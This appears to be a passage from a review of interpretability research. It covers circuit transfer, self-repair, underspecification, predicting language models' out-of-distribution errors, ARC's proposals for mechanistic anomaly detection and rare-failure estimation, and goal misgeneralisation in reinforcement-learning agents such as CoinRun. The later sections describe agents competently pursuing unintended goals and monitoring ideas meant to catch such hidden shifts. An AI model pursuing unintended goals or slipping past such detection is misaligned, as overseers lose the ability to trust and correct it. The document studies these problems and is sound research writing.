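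The clusters are better evidence than these descriptions, which were written by a language model. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed a statistical test of whether the description fitted. But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) divided up the model's activity in a different way and also found subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders. If a mechanism is the whole procedure from input to output, GPT-2 Small probably has two mechanisms here that end in the same step.

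Such sharing may be common. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and argues that part of it is a general procedure for copying from a list of options. Franco and colleagues also tested a multilingual model on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. The circuits for different languages shared heads but used partly different signals. They still clustered first by the order of the names, then by language within each order.

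### Adding longer numbers

A single procedure, adding the digits column by column and carrying, can add numbers of any length. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested whether Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, uses the same circuit regardless of the number of digits. They divided addition problems into 64 classes by the length of each number, from one digit plus one digit to eight digits plus eight, and gave the model two solved examples before each problem.

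For each class, they ran the model on one problem, inserted a single head's output from another problem of the same class, and measured how much the probability of the other problem's answer rose. Repeating this for every head gave them a profile of which heads matter for that class. They say that the model goes through an *algorithmic phase transition* between classes $t$ and $t'$ if

$$\rho(C_t, C_{t'}) \ge \varepsilon,$$

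where $C_t$ is the smallest circuit that explains class $t$, $\rho$ is a measure of the distance between circuits and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. In practice they compared the profiles, using correlations and a two-dimensional map that places similar profiles close together.

Addition problems fall into three groups, depending on which attention heads most influence the model's answer. When both numbers have the same length, the most influential heads are mostly in layers 14 to 17. When only one number has a single digit, influence peaks in the early layers and again in the later ones, and the heads involved depend on which number is longer. In all other problems, influence is spread through the model and many of the heads from the other two groups are involved, so the model may be running both kinds of circuit together. Sums of two one-digit numbers also differed from sums of longer numbers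 with equal lengths, perhaps because the model has memorised the answers.

The profiles differ, but this is weak evidence of sharp switches. Sun and colleagues proposed the three groups after looking at the model's accuracy, not by choosing a value for $\varepsilon$ and using it to divide the problems. Their mapping method, t-SNE, can also make gradual variation look like separate clusters. Finally, accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. If the model rarely answers either problem correctly, inserting a head's output can't raise the answer's probability by much, so the profiles of hard classes are probably noisier whatever mechanism the model uses.

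The model may not have a general algorithm for addition. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cite a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule that favours a set of answers rather than a single one. Suppose one rule favours answers in the eighties when the numbers are close to 45 and 38, and another favours answers ending in 3 when the last digits are 5 and 8. For 45 + 38, 83 is the only answer that both rules favour. For 45 + 39, the first rule still applies, but the model needs a different rule about last digits to get the 4 in 84.

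On this account, a switch is a change in which heuristics fire. Similar problems would share most of their heuristics, so the mechanism could change gradually from one problem to the next, with no boundary. Sun and colleagues can't rule this out with their profiles, because they inserted only the outputs of attention heads and could have missed heuristics that MLP neurons carry out.

### Do circuits transfer between versions of a task?

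Rai and colleagues tested the assumption, common in research on circuits, that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. They made 32 versions of four tasks. The tasks were the indirect object task, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. They compared versions that differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the word order, or the use of letters instead of names. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

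For each version, they used an automated method to rank the model's connections by importance and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then calculated its *faithfulness*,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. A circuit *transfers* to another version if it scores about as well there as that version's own circuit. Rai and colleagues allowed a shortfall no larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

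| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing names with letters ("Person X" for "John"), one in each of the three models. Another, in Llama, pairs prompts that have three people with prompts that have an extra sentence. The other three pair entity binding prompts that ask about boxes at different positions in the list, and one of the two positions is always the last.

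These failures vary in strength. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names fell 27 percentage points short on letters, and the circuit for letters fell 12.7 points short on names, against an allowance of 4 points. In one of the entity binding pairs, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 points, against an allowance of 5.3. The allowance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which also matters. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same version's prompts shared only 58% of their combined connections, compared with 30% to 48% for the seven failing pairs.

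### What one-way transfer can mean

For most pairs of versions, the circuit transferred in only one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that one version's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or that the versions use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last-box circuit itself scored 0.93. But the last-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the first-box circuit's own 0.80. The model may need extra steps to find the last box.

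Their detailed scores suggest another explanation: the method sometimes finds one circuit better than the other. Qwen's three-box circuit scored 0.41 on the three-box version and 0.82 on the two-box version. The two-box circuit did better on both, scoring 0.82 and 1.11. This pair counts as one-way transfer, but one mechanism need not include the other, because the three-box circuit may just be a poor account of what the model does.

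A circuit can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason, because a score above 1 counts as a success. The original indirect object circuit would pass on the prompts with three occurrences of "Mary", where it scored 2.6 times as high as the model, but Nainani and colleagues showed that the ablation caused this high score.

For these reasons, the number of pairs with truly different mechanisms could be higher or lower than seven. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for the two name orders transfer well in only one direction. The circuit for "John and Mary" scored 0.55 on "Mary and John", close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The circuit for "Mary and John" scored only 0.52 on "John and Mary", compared with 0.85 for that order's own circuit. Franco and colleagues' signals suggest that the model handles the two orders differently, but the transfer scores alone could also mean that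 one circuit is less complete.

The results for addition don't contradict Sun and colleagues, because Rai and colleagues varied the wording and the number of terms, not the length of the numbers. The results are also consistent with the heuristics account. Each circuit comes from an average over 600 prompts, so it could contain many heuristics, of which the model uses only a few on each problem.

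### Can the discovery method hide or create a switch?

Averaging over prompts can hide a switch, as Rai and colleagues demonstrated by mixing two tasks on purpose. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily take it for one mechanism. (With a cruder way of ranking connections, the mixed circuit worked for addition but hardly at all for entity binding.)

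They address this by first grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, most prompts were grouped mainly with others of their own version, and in four pairs the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different versions. Random grouping separated the versions in two of the seven. For pairs that had transferred in at least one direction, the method's grouping was not consistently better than a random one. The method needs no list of candidate mechanisms, so it could reveal a switch nobody had thought to test for, but so far it seems to detect only large differences.

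Discovery methods can also create the appearance of a switch. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with the full model separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, they tested Wang's circuit and three found by automated methods. The circuits agreed with the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of cases when it was right, but gave the same wrong answer in only 11.4% to 41.7% of cases when it was wrong.

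When Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads that Wang's circuit had left out, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors instead of 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In the cases they traced, the restored heads changed what the circuit's own name movers attended to. The missing heads may therefore influence every prompt and change the answer on only a few, rather than form a separate mechanism that the model uses when it makes a mistake. These few may not simply be the prompts where the model barely prefers one name, because Wang's circuit still matched wrong answers less often than right ones when the researchers compared answers with similar margins.

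The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Wang's circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors when the rest of the model was set to average values, and 40.6% when Zhang and colleagues used activity from other prompts. Both tests used the same weights. Evidence that a model has changed circuits is therefore more convincing if the change appears with several kinds of ablation.

### Self-repair

Another problem is that models often compensate for an ablation, which is called *self-repair*. In the indirect object task, Wang's team found *backup name movers*, heads that copy the right name when the main name movers are disabled. If these heads start working only after the ablation, then the ablation itself makes the model switch mechanisms.

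*The Hydra Effect* describes self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, layer 20 gave more support to the model's original answer. Several late MLPs that normally lower the probability of that answer also lowered it less.

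The developers trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them, and that might therefore give a model backup parts. Self-repair may instead be a side effect of how the parts normally interact.

Ablation may have a side effect through normalisation. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. If an ablation makes the stream 10% smaller, this division makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger, although no other part has changed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes some self-repair to normalisation, but in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

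Their own explanation is that some components oppose the main signal even in the intact model. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 3. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects and lowers the score by 3 rather than 5, so something seems to have made up for the other 2. A true reserve that added nothing until the main neuron was ablated, and then added 2, could produce the same drop, from 5 to 2.

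A partial ablation can distinguish these two cases, which a single full ablation can't. Halving the main signal would cause a drop of 1.5 points with a constant opponent, and 2.5 with a reserve that had not yet switched on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines at three strengths of the signal, and these lines also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of the component's range. The lines may not continue much further, since the response levelled off once the researchers reversed the signal to more than its original strength.

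Later components also tended to respond more strongly to changes in the signal when their input weights more closely matched the direction in which a main neuron writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the connection existed before any ablation. It would also help explain why self-repair looks noisy, since setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal, and therefore of opposition, on each prompt.

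In these tests, most of the measured self-repair therefore looks like a side effect. A few later components did not clearly follow the pattern, so some may be real backups. The straight lines cover the range of signals that occur on ordinary prompts, which suggests that a weaker signal on a new prompt would usually shift the balance between components gradually, without activating a separate backup. The largest model in these experiments has about 9 billion weights, so this conclusion may not apply to today's leading models.

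## Can behaviour outside the training distribution be predicted from the mechanism?

If we know which mechanism a network uses, we can often predict its answers on inputs unlike its training data. For example, we can predict that a network that identifies circles by their red colour will get blue circles wrong. Usually, though, researchers know only how well a network scores on a standard test, and networks with almost the same score can behave very differently on other inputs.

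### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same source, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

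They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best copy was therefore far from applying a grammatical rule reliably, and the copies seem to have differed in how much they relied on the shortcut. They scored fairly similarly to one another on five of the test's six main categories.

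The weights also reflect the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by whether paths of low loss connect them. These groups nearly matched those based on scores for the word-overlap pairs. This fits Lubana and colleagues' results on pasted boxes. It also suggests that researchers could assign a new copy to a group without testing it on the word-overlap pairs, if they already had a copy of each kind to compare it with.

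Some differences between runs are due to luck, because a test contains a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the runs. This kind of luck can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66.2%.

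### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Details such as the random starting weights then determine which network it returns. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, the data favour the shortcut, so every well-trained network should fail in much the same way.

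Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. However, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

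To look for the same problem in real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened versions, so the spread depended on how the photographs had changed. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs showed no clear correlation with its accuracy on the altered ones.

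D'Amour's team also pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 copies agreed with human ratings about equally well. The team then checked whether each copy rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They compared these preferences with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some copies relied much more on gender stereotypes than others. The team also found that ten copies of an eye disease classifier differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

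### How the data decide between two rules

The training data can make one outcome much more likely. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The two rules gave the same result for every question in the training data.

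Which rule the models learned depended on a different part of the training data, in which they only had to copy statements. When these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When no statement had such a clause, none of the 50 runs learned that rule. All runs scored 100% on new questions of the kind seen in training, regardless of which statements they had copied.

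The outcome was harder to predict when the training data mixed both kinds of statement. Runs that stabilised scored either 100% or 0% on questions for which the rules differ. Others kept fluctuating, so predicting their final score would require knowing when training stopped. The outcome also depended on the number of distinct sentence structures. In the experiments with statements that favour the hierarchical rule, models memorised the structures when there were fewer than 5, trained unstably with 5 to 20, and reliably learned the hierarchical rule with 50 or more.

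### Runs that split into two groups

When runs split like this, the average score can be misleading. Suppose 30% of runs score 80% on some task and the rest score zero. The average is 24%, but no run scores close to that. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and the expected score if it does.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such splits by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, one group of runs did well on the longer numbers and another did badly. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump, because one model might fall in the unsuccessful group and the next larger one in the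 successful group.

The split also appeared in a measure based on the loss, so it did not come from marking every slightly wrong answer as a failure. Size does set a limit, however, since single-layer transformers of every width tested failed on the longer numbers, even though they perfectly added numbers of the lengths seen in training.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They made 80 versions of the model, each with different random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the data were questions, most models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored close to 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about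 25% or higher. The low-scoring and high-scoring models differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, so this experiment is weaker evidence about competing rules than the grammar experiments are.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Different mechanisms can give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two mechanisms that can both be perfectly accurate. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles of two numbers on a circle. The Pizza averages their positions on the circle.

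On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

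This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formulas for the two mechanisms' scores show the same weakness. On one circle, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) \quad\text{(Clock)}, \qquad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) \quad\text{(Pizza)}.$$

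The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found that a small change in architecture determined which mechanism a network learned. They blended ordinary attention with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention makes easier, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute. Networks learned the Pizza when their attention was mostly uniform and the Clock when it was mostly ordinary. In wider networks, the shift from Pizza to Clock came at a higher share of ordinary attention.

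A perfect Clock and a perfect Pizza give the same answers to all 3,481 possible sums modulo 59, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in how confident they are and in how damage affects them. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in each network, the Pizza's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the Clock's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

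### Predicting errors from causal features

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a language model's mechanism helps predict when the model will be wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They reasoned that a model that solves a task by a systematic mechanism will probably answer a new prompt correctly if it still uses that mechanism and incorrectly if it doesn't.

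Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from a description of the mechanism. In the indirect object task, for example, the model has to compute whether the right name came first or second. They search the model's internal activity for the part that holds this information, then test a candidate by moving it from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changes as the description predicts.

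To judge a new prompt, they copy this part of the model's activity on it into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose the right name comes second in the new prompt. In "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model would normally answer "Anna", but after the copy it should answer "Tom". If the copy has the expected effect in most of the other prompts, the new prompt has produced a clear signal that the rest of the mechanism can use, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

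Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. The five tasks were the indirect object task, checking whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task, they made changes that shouldn't affect how to solve it but lowered the model's accuracy.

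The measure is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows one change for each task and uses the best of the four versions of the probability method.

| Change to the prompts | Answer probability | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
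| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and on average it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. Its advantage was much less clear on familiar prompts. For prices in the familiar currency, the probe scored higher, at 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. The probe had apparently learned signs of a correct answer that were no longer reliable when the currency changed.

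The method was less useful when researchers knew little about the mechanism. This was the case for the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share only their format. On familiar questions of this kind, the model's own probabilities predicted errors slightly better than the method did. Some features in early layers predicted errors poorly even though they strongly affected the answer, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

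This kind of prediction is also limited, because researchers have to run the model on the new prompt first and then get only an estimate of whether its answer is right. The estimate doesn't show what a wrong answer will be or which other mechanism produced it. The reasoning behind the method can also fail, because a model could stop using the known mechanism and still answer correctly, as both the Clock and Pizza mechanisms can.

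### Simplified models that fail elsewhere

Researchers often simplify a network to understand it, then treat the simplified version as an account of what the full one does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an account still holds on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep.

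They then simplified the network by projecting the vectors that the second attention layer compares onto the four directions in which these vectors varied most on the training data. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would have expected the original to generalise worse than it did.

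A different simplification led to the opposite mistake. When the second layer could attend only to its best match, the network again behaved like the original on familiar strings. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original scored about 75% and the simplified network did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also simplified larger networks trained on Java code, and found that the simplified versions were less faithful to the originals when tested on other programming languages.

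A feature can vary little in the training data and still matter elsewhere. If an easy feature has a variance of 9 and a hard one a variance of 0.1, dropping the hard feature preserves about 99% of the total variance but loses all information about that feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned both kinds of feature. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only the two main directions of variation, but needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

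Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with these failures. They left the full model in place and used interventions to find the parts that affect its answers, whereas Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional version kept only the directions with the most variation. Huang's group also had an easier question, since noticing that a known mechanism is no longer working properly is easier than predicting what the model will do instead. But their features also come from familiar prompts, so they could miss something that matters only on very different ones. The circuit that Wang's team found for the indirect object task had this kind of gap.

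### Right answers for the wrong reason

A network can also switch mechanisms and still answer correctly. Suppose it normally recognises circles by shape but uses colour in dim pictures. If the circles in the dim pictures happen to be red, its answers stay correct and the switch is visible only in its internal activity. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag such cases. Researchers would first explain why the network does well on inputs they trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new output.

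So far this is only a proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) includes it as an optional part of its plans. In the post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or given serious evidence for it. Work on it is mostly on hold, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Counterfactual simulation does something similar in a narrow setting, where researchers already know a mechanism that works and want to find wrong answers. A general detector would have to recognise a suspicious mechanism even when the answer looks right. It would also have to avoid flagging new mechanisms that are harmless. For example, a detector that had seen only the Clock might flag every answer from the Pizza.

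### Estimating rare behaviour

Ordinary testing can easily miss a mechanism that takes over only on rare inputs. Suppose a network fails only when some internal quantity exceeds 5, and that quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network will fail about once in 3.5 million inputs, so there is a 75% chance that a million random tests will find no failure. But someone who knows the threshold and the distribution can calculate the failure rate without running any tests.

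ARC hopes to make this kind of calculation possible for powerful AI systems. Researchers would record new structure in a model's weights as it forms during training. They would use these records to improve an estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower that estimate.

The estimates are supposed to be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not defined precisely. The main idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post's example scores each whole number up to $2^{30}$ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers average 0.04, ordinary sampling suggests that the average for all the numbers is also about 0.04. A mechanistic estimate could start from zero, on the assumption that even and odd are equally common, and treat the 1,000 results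 as information about those numbers only. The estimate would then move to 0.00000004.

Such an estimate will be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. ARC's working principle is that such an error always has a structural reason, which researchers could add to the calculation. For neural networks, that structure would include the mechanisms that training has built.

ARC reports much more limited results. It has a method for estimating the average output of multi-layer perceptrons when the inputs follow a bell curve. The method calculates summary statistics, such as means and variances, layer by layer. On average over networks with random weights, it is more efficient than running the network on samples. Trained networks are harder because their weights are not random. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using structure to correct an estimate,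 and that it has spent very little time on realistic inputs.

ARC wants to study networks during training because a finished network might be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and the same might be true of a network's weights. Nanda and colleagues tracked circles as they formed in a network learning modular addition, but they already knew what to look for.

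### What a forecaster needs

To predict behaviour on an unfamiliar input, a forecaster needs a list of the mechanisms that the network might use, some idea of when each one dominates, and inputs on which they give different answers. If one mechanism dominates at a time, the chance of an output $y$ on an input $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{regime}, x)\; P_m(y \mid x),$$

where $P(m \mid \text{regime}, x)$ is the chance that mechanism $m$ dominates under the given training conditions and on this input, and $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the chance that it produces $y$.

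For example, suppose that 70% of training runs on some mixture of sentences learn the hierarchical rule for forming questions and the rest learn the linear one. Before training, we can predict a 70% chance that the network will turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the right question, and a 100% chance for a sentence on which both rules agree. After training, testing the network on a few sentences like the one about the unicorn should show which rule it has learned, making predictions for similar sentences much more certain.

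Listing the candidate mechanisms is often the hardest part of making a prediction. Researchers have four candidates for Markov chains, and for some simpler tasks they have a formula for when memorising takes over. But even in modular addition, only 34.3% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers clearly arranged the numbers in circles, as both the Clock and Pizza mechanisms do. For language models, researchers are often unsure whether a model uses the same mechanism for two versions of a task, as the comparison of 136 pairs showed.

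Researchers can train several copies of a network and see where they disagree, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same object classes in unusual settings. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut. In McCoy and colleagues' standard test, all 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 examples wrong, though some of those examples may have been mislabelled.

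## What follows for the goals a trained system pursues?

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may do nothing sensible, or it may competently do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*. "Goal" here only describes behaviour. The agent acts as if it were trying to earn a certain reward, which may not be the one used in training. If two rewards coincide throughout training, as colour and shape did for the red circles and blue squares, training can't determine which one the agent will follow elsewhere.

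### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end, so running right earned as much as heading for the coin. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

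The share of coins collected understates this failure, because an agent can hit the coin without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

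When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the tests, and randomising more levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55.5% of levels with a randomly placed coin, running right failed in only about 0.9% of all training levels. Rare exceptions don't always have this effect, and Shah and colleagues' networks apparently memorised theirs. Memorising is probably harder in CoinRun because the agent would need a separate route for each exceptional level, while heading for the coin works in all of them.

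How much reward the wrong rule loses probably matters as well as how often it fails. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. An agent in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner first loses little time when the cheese is nearby.

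In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Image networks also tend to prefer colour to shape. Neither choice is clearly wrong here, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape defined the goal.

An agent can also treat a step towards the reward as the goal. In a game with keys and chests, one agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest it learned to collect keys partly because keys are a more frequent signal than chests.

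### The actor and the critic

These agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two can appear to have different goals, even though training adjusts the actor according to the critic's estimates. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so anyone inferring the goal from the critic alone would have expected the agent to stop there, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases.

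It can therefore be unclear what an agent's goal is, or whether it has one at all. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an observed path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The formula for $p_{\text{agt}}$ treats the path as coming from an agent that aims for some reward $R$, while the formula for $p_{\text{dev}}$ treats it as coming from an arbitrary policy $d$ with no particular aim. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward or policy. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is still larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

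On a small grid, a simulated agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as the environment grows.

### Does training favour learned search?

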